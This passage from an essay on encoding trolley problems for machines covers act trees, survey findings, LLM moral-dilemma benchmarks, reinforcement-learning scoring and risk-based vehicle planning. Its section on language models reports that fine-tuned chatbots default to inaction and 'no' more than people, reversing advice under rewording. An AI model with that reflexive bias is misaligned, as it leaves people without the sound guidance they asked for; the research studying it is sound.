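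These proposals differ on whether something counts as a means because of the agent's plan or because of its causal role. A program that tests for means by deleting facts uses the causal definition. The modeller then does not need to describe the agent's mind, but the test can distinguish only those facts and events that the model represents separately.

### Contact without consent

Mikhail's answer is to look for a different harm, *battery*, which he took from criminal and tort law. Battery is, roughly, harmful or offensive contact with someone's body without consent, and it does not require a death. In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007) and *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), he argued that people unconsciously analyse a story into a structure of acts and then apply prohibitions like those in law to it.

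He drew these structures as act trees, a kind of diagram he adapted from Goldman. The main line runs from what the agent does with his body to his goal, and contains his means. Side effects branch off it. In simplified form, the trees for the two cases are:

| | Main line | Side branch |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | throw the switch → turn the train → keep it from killing the five | the train hits the man → he dies |
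| Footbridge | throw the man → make the train hit him → keep it from killing the five | he dies |

To build a tree, Mikhail orders the acts by time and breaks verbs such as "kill" into a cause and a result. He then marks the good and bad effects. Unless the story suggests otherwise, he assumes the agent is aiming at the good effects, so he treats whatever leads to them as a means.

The death is on a side branch in both trees. Mikhail therefore accepts the division of events that leads the finer models to permit the push, but he still condemns the push because the battery is on the main line of the tree. In the side-track case, the collision is also a battery, but it does not help save the five.

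His answer also applies to the divided 2015 model. If the modeller adds a right not to be struck, which the impact ends, the impact becomes undesirable. Because the impact also prevents the deaths of the five, the program again forbids the push. The switch remains permissible because the impact on the side track prevents no deaths.

| Event calculus model | Undesirable event after the push | Does it prevent the five deaths? | Verdict on the push |
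|---|---|---|---|
| One crash (published) | the crash | yes | forbidden |
| Impact, then death | the death | no | permitted |
| Impact, then death, with a right not to be struck | the impact and the death | the impact does | forbidden |

Battery, however, includes unwanted contact that does no injury. Suppose a bystander can reach the lever only by shoving past a stranger, who is annoyed but unhurt. The shove is battery, and it is a means to saving the five. A program that forbids every bad means would forbid it, because double effect compares the sizes of the harm and the benefit only in a separate condition. A usable rule would have to permit trivial contact, and the modeller would have to decide what counts as trivial.

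### What the surveys found

The psychologists Marc Hauser and Fiery Cushman, with Mikhail and others, tested these distinctions in an online survey of several thousand people, reported in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007). Participants read short stories and said whether it was morally permissible for the character to act. Two of the four stories that the paper describes in detail use the looping track. The simulations in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* are based on this study.

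| Story | What stops or slows the train | The collision with the man is | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | nothing; it leaves the main track | a side effect | 85% |
| Loop, with a heavy object behind the man | the object | a side effect | 72% |
| Loop, with a heavy man | the man | a means | 56% |
| Footbridge | the man | a means | 12% |

The order of approval fits Mikhail's analysis, but the sizes of the gaps are hard to explain with it. The two loop stories differ mainly in whether the collision is a means, and approval differs by 16 percentage points. Approval differs by 73 points between the switch and the footbridge, so most of that gap must come from something else, or from the means combined with something else. A small majority also approved of turning the train towards the heavy man on the loop, which a strict ban on battery as a means forbids. In the earlier experiments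 that Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs matched, a majority disapproved, so opinion on this case seems close to evenly split.

The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues (2009) found one candidate in *Pushing Moral Buttons*. About 31% of their participants approved of pushing the man by hand, but about 63% approved of using a switch some distance away to drop him through a trapdoor. In both versions the train hits him without his consent and his body saves the five, so the act trees would have the same harm on the main line. The main difference was whether the agent used his own muscular force, which none of the footbridge models discussed here represents.

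Approval of the push also varies between samples. In a study of 70,000 people in 42 countries, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found that 81% supported acting in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order is the same as in 2007, but about half accepted the push. The studies recruited and questioned people differently, so the levels are hard to compare. Still, a programmer who treats "most people object to the push" as the correct output is relying on a finding that depends on whom researchers ask and how.

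The 2007 survey also found that few people who judged the switch and footbridge cases differently could give an adequate reason. Mikhail took this as a sign that they apply rules they cannot state. The finding fits his theory, but it would also fit a gut reaction to pushing that follows no rule about means.

### Where to stop dividing

Every model in this section lists a death as the effect of some event. In the published planning model the push kills the man, and in the finer planning model the tram does. In the divided event calculus model, an event called "die" follows the impact. A modeller could add events for broken ribs, loss of blood and a stopped heart, but would still have to stipulate that the last one results in death. A dynamic encoding moves this stipulation further from the agent but still needs it.

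The level of detail therefore needs a justification, which the story partly provides. A model should represent two facts separately if one could be true without the other and the moral rule treats them differently. Being on the track and being dead meet this standard, since the man is alive on the track until the trolley reaches him. So do being struck and being dead, because people sometimes survive collisions. Both published footbridge models are too coarse to meet this standard.

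The man could survive the collision, but his body could not stop the trolley without touching it. This gives Mikhail's level of description an advantage over one at which the death is the means, because any accurate description of the rescue must include the contact.

A program can still miss the connection between the harm and the rescue. Suppose the modeller of the 2015 rules keeps the right not to be struck but divides the impact again, into a contact that hurts the man and a stop that ends the trolley's run. The contact is undesirable but prevents nothing directly, and the stop prevents the five deaths without violating anyone's right. Since no single event both violates a right and prevents the deaths, the printed rule on means permits the push again.

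This time the fault is in the rule, and a small change fixes it. The rule should forbid an action if a harmful event *leads to* the event that prevents the other harm, even when the two events are distinct. The contact leads to the stop, so the program forbids the push no matter how many steps lie between them. The change does not make the man's death a means, because his death still does not lead to anything that helps the five.

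A modeller can therefore test a chosen level of detail by dividing the decisive event once more and running the program again. If the verdict changes although the story has not, either the rule is missing a connection, as here, or the coarser model merged two facts that the moral principle needs to keep separate. If the verdict stays the same, further detail is probably unnecessary for that principle.

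The check cannot determine which harm ought to matter. A finely divided model forbids the push only if the modeller holds that it is wrong to strike a person, or to endanger him, for the sake of others and without his consent. Mikhail and Quinn offer versions of that premise. A modeller who rejects them and thinks that only the death counts has no good reason to treat the death and the fall as one event, and should accept that double effect then permits the push unless pushing is wrong in itself.

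## Learned systems and automated vehicles

Language models and driving software learn much of their behaviour from data, so nobody writes rules for them such as "pulling the lever kills one person", but somebody still has to describe the dilemma. A language model usually receives a short text listing who will die under each option. An agent that learns by trial and error in a simulation receives a score when certain events happen. A vehicle's planning software uses estimates of how likely and how severe each injury is. In all three cases, someone has to choose whether to state the deaths or derive them.

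### Two groups and a failed brake

The largest collection of human judgments about such dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. The survey replaces the trolley with a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which must kill one of two groups. People in more than 200 countries gave about 40 million answers.

Each option is in effect a direct encoding, because the victims are specified rather than worked out from how the car moves. The survey varied nine attributes of the options. Six concern who the victims are and how many, and the other three are whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are obeying the law, and whether the car swerves or stays on course. The difference between acting and not acting is therefore one of the nine attributes. None of the options saves people by using someone's body to stop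 the car, so the survey cannot test the condition of double effect that forbids using a harm as a means.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, turned the survey into a test for language models and removed any mention of the car's course. The models had reacted to whether an option was worded as "swerving" or "keeping going", so the researchers simply listed the two groups, in both orders. To discourage refusals, they also began the model's answer for it with a statement that the car should save one of the groups. The resulting dilemma is a choice of whom to rescue, with no default and no killing.

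They wrote 460 dilemmas in English and used Google Translate to put them into 107 languages, which makes 98,440 if both orders count. For each of 19 models they calculated six preferences, such as how often the model saved the larger group. They then measured the model's distance from the survey's participants:

distance = √(sum over the six preferences of (human share − model share)²)

The largest possible distance is √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 series, had distances below 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points on each preference. GPT-4o mini was furthest from the participants, mainly because it nearly always chose the same side. For example, it saved humans over animals every time, while people's answers varied.

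A model that always saves five people instead of one is further from the survey results than a model that saves the five only as often as the participants did, so a large distance does not necessarily indicate a moral mistake.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) reports a larger test that kept all nine attributes and covered 52 models, most with 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each. It estimated how much each attribute changed the chance that a group would be spared. The preference for saving more people over fewer was above 0.9 in versions of GPT-4, compared with about 0.6 in people. Some preferences reversed between versions of the same model. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians (−0.7), while a later one favoured pedestrians (0.7).

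These models had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing those labels to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models do not hold. This casts serious doubt on the figures above, although Jin and colleagues used neither pair of labels and tested two models on paraphrases. In about 76% of cases, at least four of five paraphrases produced the same answer.

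Labels such as "swerve" and "push" make no difference to a logic program, but a language model has learned associations with them, so it can respond to features of an act that the list of victims leaves out. The experimenter cannot easily tell whether the response reflects a moral distinction or only the wording.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gives ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions, answer options and rating scale that earlier studies gave to people. This makes the answers easier to compare, but any fault in the original description of the scenario remains.

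### What happens if the model says no

A dilemma that only lists the victims of each option cannot show whether a model prefers inaction, because neither option is the default. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied that preference in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, using dilemmas such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. They gave 13 moral dilemmas to four language models and 285 people in the United States, according to a news report on the study, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The models also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

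Both tendencies appeared again in a second study, with 474 new participants, when the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. People's answers stayed fairly stable. In a further comparison, the version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without fine-tuning had neither. This suggests that the preference for inaction came from the fine-tuning rather than from the text the model first learned from.

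Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test from 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. The friend will act only if the driver says so in one version, and unless the driver objects in the other. Both versions have the same possible outcomes, but doing nothing leads to a different one in each. By the paper's definition, a model shows *omission bias* if it chooses inaction in both versions.

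The switch case could be written in the same way:

| What happens by default | Question to the bystander | Result of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The trolley stays on the main track | Will you have it diverted? | five deaths |
| A colleague is about to divert the trolley | Will you stop the diversion? | one death |

Someone who cares only about the number of deaths answers "yes" and then "no". Answering "no" twice counts as omission bias. But on her later view, Thomson would also answer "no" twice, since she would leave the trolley heading for the five and would certainly not send it back towards them once it was due to turn. The test relies on the assumption that a consistent agent must prefer the same outcome however it comes about. This assumption is moral as well as logical, even though Lee and colleagues say that their measure does not treat action or inaction as superior.

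The rate of omission bias among the eight main models ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. In each of three model families, the larger model had the lower rate. For instance, the rate for Llama 3.1 was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to act in both versions 23% of the time, more than any other model, so its low rate of omission bias does not mean that the framing had no effect on its answers. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

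The rates also come from unusually contested dilemmas. Lee and colleagues prompted a language model to answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher, and kept only the dilemmas on which these personas clearly disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

This measure also can't distinguish omission bias from a tendency to say "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions of every dilemma. Cheung and colleagues had found the two tendencies separately. Adding a version in which "yes" means inaction would help to separate them.

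Instructions also changed the rates. Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering lowered the average rate. Asking it to imagine the reversed version of the dilemma raised the average, although a consistent answer would seem to need that comparison.

### Scoring a simulated collision

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns which behaviour brings the highest total. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman applied this method to trolley problems in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), using a *grid world*, a simple simulation made of squares. The trolley moves along the track at each step. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley turns towards one bystander. The agent can also push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley. If the agent does neither, the trolley hits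 the group ahead.

The simulation encoded the physical events dynamically, but Ecoffet and Lehman chose how to score them morally. They gave the agent a utilitarian score that counted the people harmed and a deontological score that depended on how the harm came about. The deontological score penalised diverting the trolley, penalised pushing the man more heavily, and did not penalise letting the trolley run on. The designers built the distinction between causing one death and merely allowing others into the scores, rather than having the simulation work it out. Lindner and colleagues also built in a moral judgment when they entered −1 for pushing.

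The size of a penalty matters if the agent gives some weight to each theory. Suppose it has credence *c* in the deontological theory and 1 − *c* in the utilitarian theory. Diverting scores −1 under both theories, while doing nothing scores 0 under the deontological theory and −5 under the utilitarian one. The expected score is then −1 for diverting and −5(1 − *c*) for doing nothing, so the agent diverts the trolley if *c* is below 0.8. If the designer raises the deontological penalty to 10, the threshold falls to about 0.29, although the ranking of the options under each theory is unchanged. Ecoffet and Lehman proposed combining the theories through voting methods because their scores may have no common scale.

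Timing also matters here, unlike in the logic programs. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff 2018) explains that an agent of this kind discounts future rewards. Suppose each death scores −1 and the agent multiplies a score by 0.9 for every step it lies in the future. If the five people are 16 steps further along their track than the one person is along his, their deaths together count about 0.93 times as much as his (5 × 0.9¹⁶). An agent that maximised the total score would therefore let the five die. It would divert the trolley under a direct encoding that placed both outcomes at the same step. A designer who notices this reversal can avoid it by not discounting deaths.

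Roff objects more generally that such an agent cannot discover the right answer to a trolley problem. It would need hundreds or thousands of training runs, and someone would have to specify in advance which result counts as right. She compares it with a drone that learned to navigate by crashing more than 11,500 times. The drone could learn from its crashes because everyone agreed that crashing was bad, but people disagree about what the reward should be in a trolley problem.

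### Probability and severity of harm

A vehicle on a road rarely knows who will die. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, therefore designed a planner that compares risks. It generates many possible paths for the vehicle and predicts where other road users may go. For each person on each path, it estimates the probability *p* of a collision and the severity *h* of the harm, and multiplies them:

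risk = *p* × *h*

The planner then takes into account factors including the total risk, the risk to the worst-off person, and how equally the risks are spread. It also has a separate term for responsibility and a limit on acceptable risk.

The planner derives collisions from predicted movement, so nobody has to state that a certain path kills a certain person. But most of the ethical calculation starts from a list of risks, much as a utilitarian program starts from a list of deaths. Suppose one path gives a single person a 10% chance of dying and another gives 20 people a 1% chance each. A rule that minimizes expected deaths chooses the first path, with 0.1 expected deaths against 0.2, while a rule that protects the worst-off person chooses the second. Neither rule depends on how the danger arose, so the planner needs a separate term for responsibility.

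"Doing nothing" is also no longer a special case, because a planner has to choose a path at every moment and staying on course is one of the options. If the vehicle stays on course and hits five people, it has killed them, as Foot's driver would have done by failing to steer. The vehicle is in the bystander's position only when the danger comes from something else.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. An automated vehicle can either brake, letting him hit and kill them, or accelerate into him, killing him and saving them. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, and takes this as evidence that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters for automated vehicles.

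His model of risky decisions has room for that difference. It contains a set of possible worlds, a credence cr(ω) in each, and for each action *a* an outcome *a*(ω) that depends on which world is actual. A utility function *u* gives every outcome a moral value. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action with the highest total of

cr(ω) × *u*(*a*(ω))

over all the worlds. Keeling defines an outcome broadly enough to include whether the vehicle killed someone or allowed him to die.

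Suppose there are five pedestrians, the skid reaches them with probability *q*, and a death that the vehicle allows counts *w* times as much as a killing. Accelerating is worth −1 and braking −5*qw*. Accelerating is therefore better when *w*, which someone still has to choose, is greater than 1/(5*q*). If the skid is certain to reach them, the threshold is 1/5, as in the switch case. If *q* is 1/2, the threshold is 2/5.

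The model also needs a way to distinguish killings from other deaths, and predicted positions and speeds are not enough for this. The program would have to apply a test for causation in each possible world, or the designer would have to label the outcomes by hand. Including "killed" in the outcome makes the calculation possible but does not explain where the label comes from. Pereira and Saptawijaya's intention labels had the same gap in 2007.

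### Whether trolley cases bear on vehicles at all

Roff thinks the trolley problem is a distraction in this field. The bystander makes one decision and knows what will follow, but a vehicle makes a continuous series of decisions with incomplete information. She expected designers to use a *partially observable Markov decision process*. In this model, the vehicle cannot fully observe the state of the road, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. It updates these probabilities with new sensor data and chooses actions based on expected reward over time.

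This is a good objection to giving a vehicle a table of certain deaths, but engineers still have to choose the model's rewards, and Roff herself wants them to be open about how they do it. She also argues that trolley cases are unnecessary whichever theory the designer adopts, because a theory of rights would forbid killing anyone, and under act utilitarianism only the number of deaths would matter. But double effect permits some killings and forbids others with the same death toll, so a designer who accepts it needs cases that show the difference.

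Keeling replies to four charges against trolley cases, one of which resembles Roff's:

| Charge | Keeling's reply |
|---|---|
| Vehicles will not face such cases | An idealised case can still be informative, as the law for ideal gases is about real gases |
| Real collisions involve risk | Trolley cases help to decide what the utility function should value, which comes before calculating expected utility |
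| Learning systems do not follow explicit rules | The cases show what makes an action right; the vehicle need not reason from them |
| Society must agree on the values, so this is a political question | Public acceptance is necessary, but it does not make an immoral rule acceptable |

Keeling partly concedes the third charge. He accepts that it is decisive against algorithms, designed by some philosophers, that take a trolley-style list of options and return the permitted ones. Derek Leben's, for example, chooses the action that makes the lowest chance of survival among the people involved as high as possible. Such algorithms also assume that the vehicle knows how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive. Keeling wants engineers and philosophers to use trolley cases while designing the system, rather than give them to the system as input.

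Keeling offers Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm as an example of a principle that could guide designers. It distinguishes cases where the event that kills one person is part of the event that saves the others from cases where it is only a means to that event. In the switch case, Keeling treats the death as part of the same event as the rescue. A list of risks does not contain this information, and a simulation contains it only if someone has decided where one event ends and the next begins. Designers who adopted the principle would face the same problem found in the footbridge models, where dividing a crash into an impact and a death can reverse the verdict.

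Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, agrees with Keeling that solving the trolley problem would help with automated vehicles, even though the two kinds of dilemma differ in at least eight ways, including risk, responsibility and the number of people making the decision. But he doubts that anyone will solve it, because decades of work have produced no principle that fits people's judgments and is also plausible in itself. His main example of this difficulty is the finding by Greene and colleagues that most people accept the trapdoor but not the push, a difference that is hard to defend morally.

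Königs concludes that people's reactions to particular cases of this kind are unreliable, and that designers should rely on more general judgments. He therefore doubts that the Moral Machine can show how vehicles *ought* to behave, however many people answered it. Norbert Paulo, whose unpublished work Königs discusses, is less pessimistic and thinks the reactions can still be used to check principles. The trapdoor result supports Königs against anyone who treats every common verdict as correct. It is weaker evidence against the verdict on the switch case alone, because that verdict does not depend on whether someone is pushed by hand or dropped through a trapdoor.

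Königs's general judgments require different kinds of information. A designer can apply "kill fewer people" or "killing is worse than injuring" to a list of victims or a table of risks. Königs also suggests that it is more acceptable to kill someone who has broken a traffic rule, and that drivers should not shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians. To apply these judgments, the vehicle needs a record of who did what before the collision and where the danger came from.
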